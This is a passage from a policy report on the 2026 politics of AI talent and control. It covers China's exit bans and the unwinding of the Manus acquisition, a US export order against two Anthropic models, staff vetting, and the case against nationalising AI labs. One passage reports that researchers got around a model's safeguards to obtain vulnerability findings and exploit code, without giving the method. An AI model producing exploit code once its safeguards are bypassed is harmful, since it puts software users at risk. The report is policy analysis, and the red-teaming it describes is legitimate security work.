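International human rights law allows a state to limit the right to leave to protect national security, but the limit must be necessary and set out in law. When Song wrote in 2022, China had signed but not ratified the main treaty on the subject, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Exit bans in a published regulation can meet at least the requirement to be set out in law. Bans based on an unpublished list would be unlikely to meet it, even if the state had good reasons for putting someone on the list.

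### The Manus case

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as browsing the internet and writing reports with little human help. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, was a Chinese start-up founded in 2022 with offices in Beijing and Wuhan. Manus came out in March 2025 and quickly became famous. That summer the company became a Singapore business and laid off staff in China, according to ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). It kept only core technical staff from its Chinese team and stopped serving users in China, according to media reports cited in Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations* (2026).

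Meta announced on 29 December 2025 that it was buying Manus. The companies did not publish the price, but Reuters put it at about $2 billion. In less than a year, a product built by a Chinese team had moved abroad and been acquired by the parent company of an American frontier lab.

For Beijing this was a more serious loss than one engineer's resignation, because a whole team had left and taken its methods with it. If other start-ups did the same, China would pay to educate the engineers and American companies would get the results. Song and Guan now advise technology companies to take particular care in situations such as the relocation of a core team or a sale that sends technology abroad.

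The security argument was weaker for Manus than it would be for DeepSeek. Manus had built its agent on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude, so Meta was not buying a Chinese frontier model. The founders could also argue that a company in Singapore should be free to choose its owner. If China permanently treats every business started in China as Chinese, foreign investors will be more reluctant to fund new ones.

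The Chinese authorities began to investigate the acquisition. In March 2026, they barred Manus's chief executive from leaving China, according to press reports cited by CISTEC. The Straits Times, citing the Financial Times, reported that the ban covered two of the co-founders. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, does not mention a ban in its account of the case, so the evidence for it comes from foreign press reports.

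On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, announced that the country's foreign investment review office had prohibited the acquisition and ordered the parties to undo it. The Ministry of Commerce said China supported companies' international business as long as they followed Chinese law and procedures. A foreign ministry spokesman said the government followed the law in making such decisions. Analysts quoted by Global Times said the approach was not aimed at any particular country or company.

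CISTEC thinks the new regulation provides a clear legal basis for bans like the one on Manus's chief executive. But that ban came in March, six months before the regulation took effect, so officials would have needed an older power, such as the national security clause of the 2012 law. It is uncertain whether the regulation would cover such a case even now, because the order against the deal came from a foreign investment review, while the new exit ban requires a violation of rules on export control, technology trade or similar matters.

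Beijing had limited direct power over a Singapore company and its American owner, but much more over the founders if, as reported, they were in China and could not leave. That may have made Meta and Manus more willing to comply, though Meta had other reasons to avoid a fight, including the billions of dollars a year it earns from Chinese advertisers.

The separation took months. On 11 August Manus told some users to back up their data by 23 August, because it would delete what they had generated since the day of the acquisition. It said it had to delete the data to meet regulatory requirements in certain places but did not name them. On 1 September the company announced that it was independent again and that its founding team would continue to lead it.

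Beijing got only part of what it might have wanted. Meta lost Manus, but Manus promised to keep developing agents for users worldwide, and its announcement, as Global Times reports it, included no plan to return to China. The order also could not erase anything Meta's engineers had learned from Manus's staff while the two companies were together.

Bloomberg's sources said the travel approvals were not necessarily a response to Manus. The timing partly supports this, since officials were already warning AI executives against travel to the United States before Manus moved to Singapore. But according to The Business Times, the acquisition increased official fears about losing technology and talent, and Beijing also moved to limit American investment in sensitive technology companies. A founder who wants to follow Manus abroad now has to consider whether officials will let her leave, let her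 family join her, and let her sell the company after she leaves.

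## The case for barring foreign nationals from frontier models

An American engineer at OpenAI or Anthropic can fly to Singapore for a job interview without government permission, although one with a security clearance would have to report the trip. The United States has tried to protect its AI knowledge mainly by limiting which foreigners may enter the country and what technology they may see there. In June 2026 the Commerce Department went much further and told Anthropic to keep its two newest models from foreign nationals anywhere, including those on its own staff.

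The June order, the memorandum on AI and national security that President Trump issued the same month, and the reported plans to keep foreign staff away from frontier models do not limit American researchers' travel. The Constitution also gives citizens some protection against such a limit.

### Deemed exports

Suppose an Indian engineer works for an AI company in San Francisco on an H-1B visa, the main American work visa for skilled professionals. If she opens an export-controlled model, her employer may have exported technology to India under the deemed-export rule, even though she has sent nothing abroad.

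According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the rule treats any "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If the engineer had become a Canadian citizen before moving to California, the export would be to Canada, and her company might not need a licence. If she became a permanent resident of the United States, the rule would stop applying to her. When the rule does require a licence, the company has to apply for it and deny her access to the technology until the government grants it.

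Whether she has received a "release" depends on what she does with the model. If she copies the weights, she probably has, because the weights are the technology itself. But most users type a question and read the answer without seeing the weights or source code. The Harvard essay argues that this is not a release. In 2016 BIS, the export-control office, explained that potential access to technology is not a release because it reveals nothing. BIS had already given similar advice about online software in 2009, 2011 and 2014, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

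The government's best answer is distillation, since training a rival model on a frontier model's replies can transfer some of what the frontier model's weights contain. A foreign lab with thousands of accounts might do this, but an engineer asking for help with her code does not.

Even if export law does not control a model, it may control some of the model's answers. In Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel, who study how export controls apply to AI, give the example of safety tests. Before releasing a model, a lab checks whether it can help someone make a chemical weapon or break into a network. If the model gives a good answer, the employee running the test may receive controlled information. A lab that lets foreign staff run such tests could therefore violate export law by accident.

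### The order of 12 June 2026

Before June, officials had considered barring foreign staff from frontier models. Khawam and Schnabel cite a report in The Information, a technology news site, that industry objections kept the idea out of the AI executive order Trump signed on 2 June. That order set up voluntary testing and avoided a licensing regime for AI models, as Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) noted.

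Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Karen Freifeld of Reuters cites a person close to the company who said the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release.

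Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's investors, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that the company refused (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

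Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. BIS uses such letters to tell one company, confidentially and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence. They usually concern specific customers, and Just Security called the breadth of this one unprecedented. Lutnick required a licence before Anthropic provided either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a Bloomberg story carried by News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He threatened civil and criminal penalties.

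Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models. That is the legal test in one of the rules he relied on. He gave no specific details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply with the order. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, as it later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, such as a French student in Boston. That night Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. It knew which of its own employees were foreign, but those employees also needed a licence,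 so they lost access too.

In its statement, Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and said a narrow weakness should not force it to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The Commerce Department declined to comment. Over the next two and a half weeks:

- On 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, asked the administration to lift the restrictions.
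- On 15 June, Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department, after talking with the government almost every day since the order.
- On 18 June, members of Congress asked the department for its legal and factual basis, according to a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026). They also asked whether it had followed the required process of public notice and consultation with other agencies.
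- On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.
- On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign employees.
- On 30 June, he lifted the remaining controls on both models.

For four days under the partial approval, Anthropic's foreign engineers could use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, but still needed a licence for Fable 5, the safer version. Lutnick also kept the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

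On 30 June, Lutnick wrote on X that his department had "worked closely with Anthropic to analyze and approve Fable 5". He also spoke of strengthening American leadership in AI (Hadas Gold, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, 2026). *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cybersecurity News, 2026) quotes his formal letter telling Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required", even for deemed exports. Anthropic restored access on 1 July. It had promised to work with the government on security and to report malicious activity involving its models. Commerce can reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic breaks those promises or circumstances change, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*.

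### What the order achieved

As a result of the talks, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says that in over 99% of cases it blocks the method Amazon found, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The classifier works the same way for Americans and foreigners, because an American criminal could have exploited the weakness as easily as a Chinese spy.

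Export control was therefore an awkward way to address the problem. Its one practical advantage for the government was that it worked immediately, while the executive order gave officials no means to stop a release. But it kept the models from allied governments just when they were supposed to be using them for cyber defence, as the AI policy researcher Helen Toner said in the Financial Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). Rozenshtein warned that a nationality rule could also lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the weakness.

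Anthropic later tested older and weaker models on the same tasks. It says several, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities and wrote the same exploit code. If so, the order denied foreigners an ability they could already get from a Chinese company. However, Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result of its tests.

Some people suspected the government was punishing Anthropic for its quarrel with the Pentagon. Hegseth celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on comparable models. But the government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 that month, and it dropped the controls on Anthropic soon after the technical fix. Both facts suggest officials were worried about the models' cyber abilities, though they may still have treated Anthropic more harshly because they disliked it.

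Other agencies did not formally review the decision. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that no such review was required, according to S&P Global (2026). One department was therefore able to cut off a product worldwide within hours, which is a worrying precedent even for people who think the danger was real.

### The strongest case for exclusion

The case for excluding foreign nationals is much stronger when they are a lab's employees than when they are its customers. A customer can query the model, but an employee may be able to copy its weights or tell a competitor which experiments failed. A lab also already knows its employees' immigration status, so it could apply a nationality rule to them without shutting down its product.

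In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen who had worked at Google, of stealing its AI secrets to benefit China. The America First Policy Institute argues that a campaign of theft and sabotage has kept Chinese developers from falling too far behind to catch up. If that is right, preventing theft helps the United States protect its lead.

Background checks have particular trouble predicting how someone will respond to coercion. A 2017 Chinese law requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work. Investigators may correctly conclude that a researcher in San Francisco is honest and loyal to her employer, but they cannot know what she will do if the police visit her parents in Shanghai two years later. Barring her from frontier models may be unfair, but it removes the reason to threaten her parents.

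Wrongly excluding a good engineer is also easier to correct than wrongly admitting a thief, because a lab can grant access later but cannot get back stolen weights. The United States already applies similar reasoning to classified work, since security clearances are generally open only to citizens. If frontier models become as important as Aschenbrenner expects, it would be strange to protect them less carefully than ordinary military secrets.

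These arguments support a narrower rule than the June order. The police in Shanghai cannot threaten the parents of an engineer from Toronto in the same way, and Canada shares intelligence with the United States. A rule for nationals of a few rival countries would address most of the concern about coercion and exclude far fewer people.

Even a narrow rule would miss spies who are citizens. At Los Alamos, Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist, passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, but so did Theodore Hall, an American from New York. A strict nationality rule would also have excluded some of the Manhattan Project's best scientists. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when he led the team that built the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago in 1942.

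### Visa limits and fees

A government can also keep foreign researchers out before they join a lab. In October 2026, Humans First, a conservative-led group that wants stronger AI guardrails, proposed visa restrictions and export controls as part of an "America First AI Policy" (Ashley Gold, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*, 2026).

Visa limits have some advantages over a ban inside the labs. The government makes the decision, so a company does not have to investigate its own staff. A refusal also comes before the applicant has learned anything secret. Some supporters of stronger guardrails may not mind if labs hire and advance more slowly as a result. But visa limits do not affect foreigners who already work at the labs, and a researcher refused entry can still work for a competitor abroad.

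Immigration rules already make it hard to hire from abroad. Congress allows a total of 85,000 new H-1B visas a year for most companies, including 20,000 for people with advanced American degrees. When there are too many applicants, the government holds a lottery. Since February 2026, the lottery has given better odds to people in higher wage levels, which should help well-paid AI researchers. People with exceptional records can instead apply for an O-1 visa, which has no annual limit.

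In September 2025, Trump also imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions for workers outside the country, to last 12 months unless he extended it. A frontier lab that pays a researcher $1 million a year can afford the fee, but a start-up with five employees may not be able to. "Early teams can't swallow that tax," wrote Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, according to Fortune (2025). The fee is poorly targeted as a security measure, because a foreign intelligence service could easily pay it.

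Changes to H-1B visas affect technology companies more than most other employers. About 65% of approved H-1B workers have computer-related jobs, according to Brookings. Fortune reports that Indian workers received 71% of approvals in 2024 and Chinese workers 12%. A general limit on these visas would therefore mostly exclude Indian workers, who are not the main concern of people worried about Chinese espionage.

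Officials can also limit entry by refusing more applications. Brookings says the H-1B denial rate peaked at 15% in 2018, during Trump's first term. Built In's *Trump’s H-1B Visa Policies* gives 24% for the same year, apparently because it counts only petitions for new employment. Some of the jobs then move abroad. Britta Glennon of the Wharton School found that, on average, each visa rejection leads an American multinational to hire about 0.4 more people overseas.

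### How many researchers come from abroad

Khawam and Schnabel cite an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. Labs do not publish their own figures.

A nationality rule would affect less than the full 70%, because that figure includes Americans who studied abroad, as well as naturalised citizens and permanent residents, who are not foreign persons under export law. But if only a third of that 70% were foreign persons, a complete ban would still remove almost a quarter of the country's leading researchers from frontier work. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* suggested that applying the June order's terms to every lab might make it illegal to develop frontier models, because so many foreigners work on them.

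Of the researchers who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences, 38% had earned their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. Immigrants also founded or co-founded 65% of the companies on Forbes magazine's list of 50 leading AI firms, according to a 2023 study cited by the Federation of American Scientists.

### Risk-based vetting

Khawam and Schnabel want labs to decide access by the harm a person could do, instead of by nationality alone. Labs would do this through technology control plans, which defence contractors, chipmakers and universities have used for decades to set out who may see controlled technology and how the organisation protects it. In these plans, BIS looks for commitment from managers, physical and information security, personnel screening, training and regular self-evaluation.

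The checks would become stricter as an employee's access became more dangerous:

| Access | Vetting |
|---|---|
| Ordinary work with no sensitive access | Immigration status and a search of government watch lists |
| Unreleased models, or tests involving weapons and cyberattacks | A review of the person's contacts with countries of concern |
| The ability to move raw weights or turn off safeguards | A detailed questionnaire, a check for foreign influence and money problems, and continuous monitoring |

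The review of contacts would follow an existing rule for military technology, which covers regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their agents or citizens, and business or financial ties. An engineer who left China as a child and has no links there might pass more easily than an American who received undisclosed payments from a Chinese company.

In most industries, a company can track controlled information by logging who opened which file. AI labs would have to log more, because a model can produce controlled information that no file contains. Khawam and Schnabel want labs to record what employees ask their internal models and what the models answer. These records would help catch a spy and show what leaked, but they would also let a lab watch its researchers' work very closely.

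Vetting has limits that the two authors partly acknowledge. No general licence exception covers Chinese nationals, so they would still need individual licences for controlled work. Each application covers one person and includes a résumé, and the employee has to wait for the answer. For technology under the stricter military export rules, the government's policy is to refuse Chinese nationals. Labs might therefore have to exclude them from some weapons tests, whatever their records show.

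A review of researchers' contacts would burden people with family in China the most, even if nationality were not a criterion. It would not remove the risk of coercion, since a researcher could be threatened after passing every check. Continuous monitoring would help, but a lab might still notice a theft too late.

Still, vetting is the better general policy because most employees do not need access to the weights. A lab could protect the few people and systems that matter most without losing much of its staff. Exclusion is easier to defend for the few jobs in which one person could copy a frontier model.

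### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

About a week before the order against Anthropic, Trump offered labs some help with vetting staff. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretaries of defense and energy, the director of national intelligence and the director of the National Security Agency 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies to protect advanced AI, including from distillation. The partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting", sharing intelligence and improving security for data centres.

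The memorandum does not bar foreign staff or require any company to vet its employees. It also does not say whom the government should check, what would count as a failure or whether a rejected employee could appeal. The 120 days ended in early October 2026.

The government could help labs vet people for foreign influence, which labs cannot easily do alone. Under California law, an employer that pays an outside firm to investigate someone must disclose what the investigation covers, get the person's written consent and let her request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told senators that these rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a spy should not see what investigators know about her. Federal agencies could keep the sensitive information themselves and send the lab only a recommendation. Khawam and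 Schnabel also suggest that Congress override the state rules for a few sensitive AI jobs.

Under this arrangement, an employee who had done nothing wrong could lose access to the models she was hired to work on because of a recommendation whose reasons neither she nor her employer had seen. A right to have an independent official review the secret evidence would reduce that risk without showing the evidence to a possible spy.

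## The case for leaving compute and AI companies in private hands

Opponents of state ownership doubt that an AI lab would keep working after a government took it over. Some expect officials to stifle the competition that produced today's models. Others think a lab's most valuable asset is its researchers, who could resign after a takeover.

### Competition and the record of earlier technologies

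Adam Thierer bases his case for private ownership on competition in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an essay for the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets. He wrote it in June, after Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed that the government own half of the large AI companies and while Trump officials were discussing smaller stakes. Thierer rejects both ideas because both assume that AI matters too much to leave to competing companies.

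One argument for private ownership is that a market is a way of finding out what works. The public had never heard of some of today's leading AI companies a few years ago, so officials could hardly have picked them. A government that owned the industry would have to decide which companies to support, which technical approaches to fund and which uses to allow. An investor who guesses wrong loses money, but a wrong guess by a single owner could hold back the whole field.

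Thierer also expects companies to spend more effort on pleasing officials. He relies on the economist Alfred Kahn, who wrote in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry comes to confuse the public interest with the interests of the companies it regulates. President Carter later appointed Kahn to head the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline routes and fares. Kahn decided passengers would be better off without the board and helped Congress abolish it. Thierer finds the same pattern in American broadcasting and telephones, where licences and price controls protected monopolies from new competitors.

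Most of these examples involve regulation, not ownership. The Civil Aeronautics Board owned no airlines, and a government can keep newcomers out of a market without owning the companies in it. The examples are therefore at least as good an argument against licensing frontier models as against government ownership. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, made the argument against licensing after Dario Amodei called on 30 November for mandatory audits and a government power to block training or releases. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture" because large labs could absorb the costs and start-ups could not.

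U.S. Steel is a better example for Thierer. The Trump administration used its special stake in the company to stop it from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Voters there may have been grateful, but a frontier lab that had to keep an unpromising research team for similar reasons would soon fall behind. Thierer also fears that officials would use their shares to influence what AI models tell people.

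The telephone is a closer precedent for state control. On 1 August 1918, the US government took over every telephone and telegraph line in the country and put Postmaster General Albert Burleson in charge. Broadband Breakfast's *While Most Countries Put Telephones Inside the Post Office, America Tried That* reports that rates rose, the public turned against the arrangement and the government returned the lines exactly a year later. Burleson also seems to have done more than AT&T's president to restore the company's dominance. One year of wartime control is a small sample, and most prices were rising at the time, but this fits Thierer's warning that state control can strengthen a monopoly.

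Other opponents expect a state AI programme to be slow and expensive. The Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI* predicts that future administrations would require union labour or American-made equipment in public data centres. The government could avoid some of this by ordering finished machines from private suppliers, as it did with the El Capitan supercomputer. It would be harder to stop a defence programme from neglecting civilian work. *History shows that nationalizing AI will likely suffocate US innovation*, an opinion piece in The Hill, argues that the Atomic Energy Commission put weapons ahead of electricity. It adds, in an extract carried by OODA Loop, that peaceful development could have cut the cost of power almost to zero. That is hard to believe, because most of the cost of nuclear power comes from building the plants.

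Thierer's argument works only if the market stays open to newcomers. Anthropic, founded in 2021, had overtaken OpenAI as the most valuable AI start-up by June 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*, so the leaders can still overtake each other. A new company would find it much harder to catch up now. Lasn (2026), in *Anthropic Has No Moat*, counts $895 billion of chip contracts at Anthropic alone and thinks such sums keep small competitors out. Brookings' *Happy anniversary, Alexander Graham Bell. What have we learned in 150 years?* (2026) warns against waiting until private power "hardens into digital infrastructure". If that happened, R Street Institute's case for competition would become a case for antitrust action, which could still leave the companies in private hands.

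### Staff who can leave

The other argument comes from *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, an essay by jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier lab. jhallard leaves the legal questions aside, assumes that a determined government would find the powers it wanted, and asks what the government would have after using them.

A frontier lab is harder to transfer to a new owner than a steel mill because it has no settled recipe to follow. It relies on tacit knowledge, and its researchers sometimes cannot explain at first why one training run succeeded and another failed. A few specialists hold much of this knowledge. Many of them are rich enough to quit, and California law lets them join a competitor at any time. Even a buyer who can hire the individuals may not get a team that works. Meta hired researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind on packages worth tens of millions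 of dollars, yet in early 2026 it still had not rejoined the leading labs.

In the scenario jhallard describes, the Pentagon forces Anthropic to retrain Claude so that it stops refusing military requests. The staff obey, but the work takes twice as long as usual. Three or four important researchers leave within a month, and their colleagues struggle with systems they don't fully understand. Investors lose confidence, so the company can no longer pay for its chips. The government rescues it in return for seats on the board and ends up in control of a lab that has fallen behind.

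In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that government actions could harm its reputation with employees and investors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) points out that the prospectus also lists Amodei's own reputation among its risk factors.

So far, though, the financial part of the scenario has not happened. Despite Anthropic's disputes with the government in 2026, its revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Investors can evidently tolerate a good deal of hostility from Washington, but they would react differently to losing the company altogether.

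The evidence on departures is mixed as well. Amodei left OpenAI in December 2020, and 14 other researchers eventually followed him to Anthropic, according to Contrary Research. OpenAI was still able to release ChatGPT two years after he left, but it had lost the people who built its strongest competitor. When Sam Altman was briefly dismissed in 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, which helped bring him back. They had a job offer from Microsoft, which made the threat credible.

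People who object to a lab's conduct do not always resign. Sharma and Monalisa note in *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?* that after Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic, some researchers who still worked there said publicly that they shared part of his concern.

### A worked example: seizing one lab

Suppose the US government seizes one leading lab's data centres and weights. The example below makes these assumptions:

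- **Compute:** The lab has 1.2 million H100-equivalents, about as many as Anthropic used at the end of 2025. The state keeps them running but adds no more.
- **Departures:** Of 200 senior researchers, 60 (30%) leave soon after the seizure.
- **Research:** The departures and the disruption halve the pace at which the lab improves its models.
- **American competitors:** They keep improving their models at the present pace, and their compute doubles every nine months, like the computing power of newly sold chips.
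- **China:** Its best models stay seven months behind the American frontier, which is the gap that jhallard gives for early 2026.

The number of departures and their effect on research are guesses. If the lab works at a fraction r of its competitors' pace, after t months it will be (1 − r) × t months behind. At half pace, it falls three months behind in the first six months and twelve months behind in two years.

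| | First day | After six months | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seized model | Works, and is close to the best available | Works, but free models may match it | Works, but is long out of date |
| The lab's newest model | At the frontier | 3 months behind | 12 months behind |
| Compute, compared with a competitor that began with the same amount | 100% | 63% | 16% |
| Position relative to China | 7 months ahead | 4 months ahead | 5 months behind |

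On the first day after a government takes over an AI company, almost everything still works. Technicians keep the data centres running, and the model answers questions as it did the day before. It also refuses the same requests, because its developers trained those refusals into its weights. A government that wants the model to refuse fewer requests needs researchers to retrain it.

Six months after a seizure, anyone could download a model comparable to the seized one, since Lasn puts the best downloadable models about four months behind the leaders. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned over 80% of its revenue from models it had released in the previous six months, according to a passage of its filing quoted in *Anthropic's S-1* (OnlyCFO, 2026). That figure exaggerates how fast models lose their usefulness, since customers often switch to a new model just because it is available.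 An intelligence agency could keep using the seized model for years to sort documents.

After two years the chips still work, but a competitor that kept buying has about six times as much compute. The state could close this gap by spending more. Anthropic's contracts with SpaceXAI will cost it about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). A rich government can afford bills of that size, but it would find it harder to replace the 60 researchers.

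The result depends heavily on how much the departures slow the lab down. If it moves at half the pace of Chinese labs, they overtake it after 14 months, and at three-quarters of their pace, after 28 months. To stay ahead for two years, it would have to keep up about 71% of their pace. Nobody knows whether a lab that lost 30% of its senior researchers could do that, although OpenAI's recovery after 2020 suggests that it might.

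Even in the better case, the government would probably have been better off as a customer, because it could have bought a newer model from another American lab. Seizing every American lab would leave researchers with fewer other places to work, but it could slow frontier AI development across the United States. A seizure makes most sense in an emergency that lasts only a few months, when the government needs the existing model and can do without the next one.

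### Ways to keep the staff

Supporters of a state programme can reply that companies ran much of the Manhattan Project under contract. The government could likewise own the chips and weights while the researchers kept working for their existing employers. Schneier and Sanders similarly suggest splitting OpenAI and Anthropic into a computing business and a research organisation modelled on the national laboratories. Contractors employ most of the scientists at those laboratories, so federal pay scales need not apply.

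This would reduce the disruption but would not give the staff a reason to cooperate. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared Hitler would get the bomb first. Some of today's researchers chose their lab because they thought it would resist pressure to use AI in ways they considered dangerous.

The state could also match their pay, and the cost would be manageable. Paying 200 researchers $20 million each would cost $4 billion a year, about a ninth of the full annual price of the SpaceXAI contracts. But members of Congress might dislike voting for such salaries, and the offer would mean less to someone who already had $100 million. Lockwood (2024), in *A critique of the call for public AI*, calls the workforce the biggest hurdle for public AI and complains that its advocates ignore how differently government and industry work.

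The state could use contracts to slow departures, paying large bonuses in instalments over two years so that anyone who left early would give up most of the money. It would also have power over foreign researchers, whose right to stay in the country often depends on their employer. But jhallard doubts that a government can make a reluctant researcher work 80 hours a week, and one who stays only for the final instalment may not have many good ideas.

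### When AI does more of the research

The weakest point in the staff argument may be that labs are trying to automate their own research, and jhallard accepts this. A lab that depends on 200 people who could all walk out is hard to coerce, but one in which 15 executives supervise mostly automated research looks more like a defence contractor, and governments know how to put pressure on executives. If labs are heading that way, a government could wait to apply pressure until the researchers mattered less.

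Labs' plans moved towards this goal in 2026. On Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's October prospectus, the company's core plan is to have AI build better AI, and it will lose to its competitors if that plan fails. On 30 November Amodei proposed that labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one, so he probably thought such work already mattered or soon would.

But a plan to automate research doesn't show how many researchers a lab could lose today. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* notes that AI cannot yet fully improve itself. Anthropic was also selling shares, which gave it a reason to make automated research sound achievable. The researchers who choose the experiments and recognise strange results may be the last ones the company can replace with AI.

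With automation, the lab in the worked example would slow down less, because the seized weights would do some of the departed researchers' work, but its competitors would also speed up. If the frontier moved twice as fast, a lab at three-quarters of its competitors' pace would fall behind as quickly as the lab at half pace does in the example. The state would gain most by seizing a lab that could already run its research with very few people, but no lab had shown by early December 2026 that it could.

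### The railways, 1917–1920

The United States has taken over a large private industry before. In December 1917, when war traffic was jamming the railways, President Wilson put them under a new federal agency, the United States Railroad Administration. It directed more than two million workers, according to *U.S. Government Seizes Railroads*, an encyclopaedia article. The companies kept their property, although popular histories often call the takeover nationalisation. The government rented the lines and paid the owners a standard return, as Burns explains in *United States Railroad Administration (USRA)*.

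The agency ran the separate railways as one system. It cut unnecessary passenger services and suspended the laws that stopped companies from pooling traffic. It also ordered more than 100,000 cars and 1,930 steam engines, built to the latest standards, for $380 million, according to HISTORY.com's *U.S. government takes over control of nation’s railroads*. Freight traffic grew only slightly in 1918 and fell in 1919, after the war ended, so the main gain was in getting urgent goods through an overloaded network.

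It is clearer that costs rose. Claussen's *Railroad Administration, U.S* records higher wages and formal recognition of the eight-hour day. The agency raised freight rates by about a quarter in 1918, but the Treasury had to cover a loss of more than $1 billion. Some of that loss came from wartime inflation, which private managers would have faced too.

In 1918 Congress promised to return the railways within 21 months of a peace treaty (National Constitution Center, *On this day, Woodrow Wilson seizes the nation’s railroads*). The companies got them back on 1 March 1920, under closer federal supervision and with a guaranteed profit for six months. Martorelli (2024) judges the experiment "reasonably successful" but controversial. In the Second World War the government left the railway companies in charge, except for a few weeks during a labour dispute.

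The takeover shows that a state can run a complicated private industry in an emergency and then give it back. The railways, too, had to keep skilled workers, who had been leaving for better-paid jobs in arms factories, and higher wages gave them a reason to stay. But the government had a clear goal, which was to move more freight over existing lines, and an engine built in 1918 could do the same work for decades. The takeover is an encouraging precedent for pooling chips or running an existing model for the armed forces, but a much less useful one for inventing the next model.

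The rental arrangement would suit AI quite well, because labs already rent most of their compute and a government could take over the leases, though it would also have to pay the bills. econjared (2026), in *The Fantastical Promises of a $2 Trillion IPO*, puts Anthropic's compute commitments in the October filing at $795 billion, including $516 billion that Anthropic could not easily cancel.

Paying the owners would be harder. EBSCO's *The Railway Control Act* notes that the 1918 law based the railways' compensation on their earlier earnings. Anthropic has reported a net loss every year since its founding, so the same formula would give its shareholders nothing, even though the company would be worth more than $1.2 trillion at the share price it proposed in November.

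## What United States law allows

President Wilson took over the railways in 1917 under a law Congress had passed sixteen months earlier, which let the president take control of transport systems in wartime. Congress has passed no such law for data centres. To take control of AI compute today, a president would have to use statutes written for steel, copper and foreign bank accounts. To stop an American AI researcher from leaving the country, the president would have to rely on a passport law from 1926.

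### Compute under the Defense Production Act

The mildest power in the Defense Production Act (DPA) lets officials demand information from companies, and President Biden used it to make AI labs report on their training runs. The priority power is stronger because it makes companies fill government orders first, but Rozenshtein notes that officials use it routinely, including for software. An order for faster access to an existing AI model would therefore be easy to defend in court.

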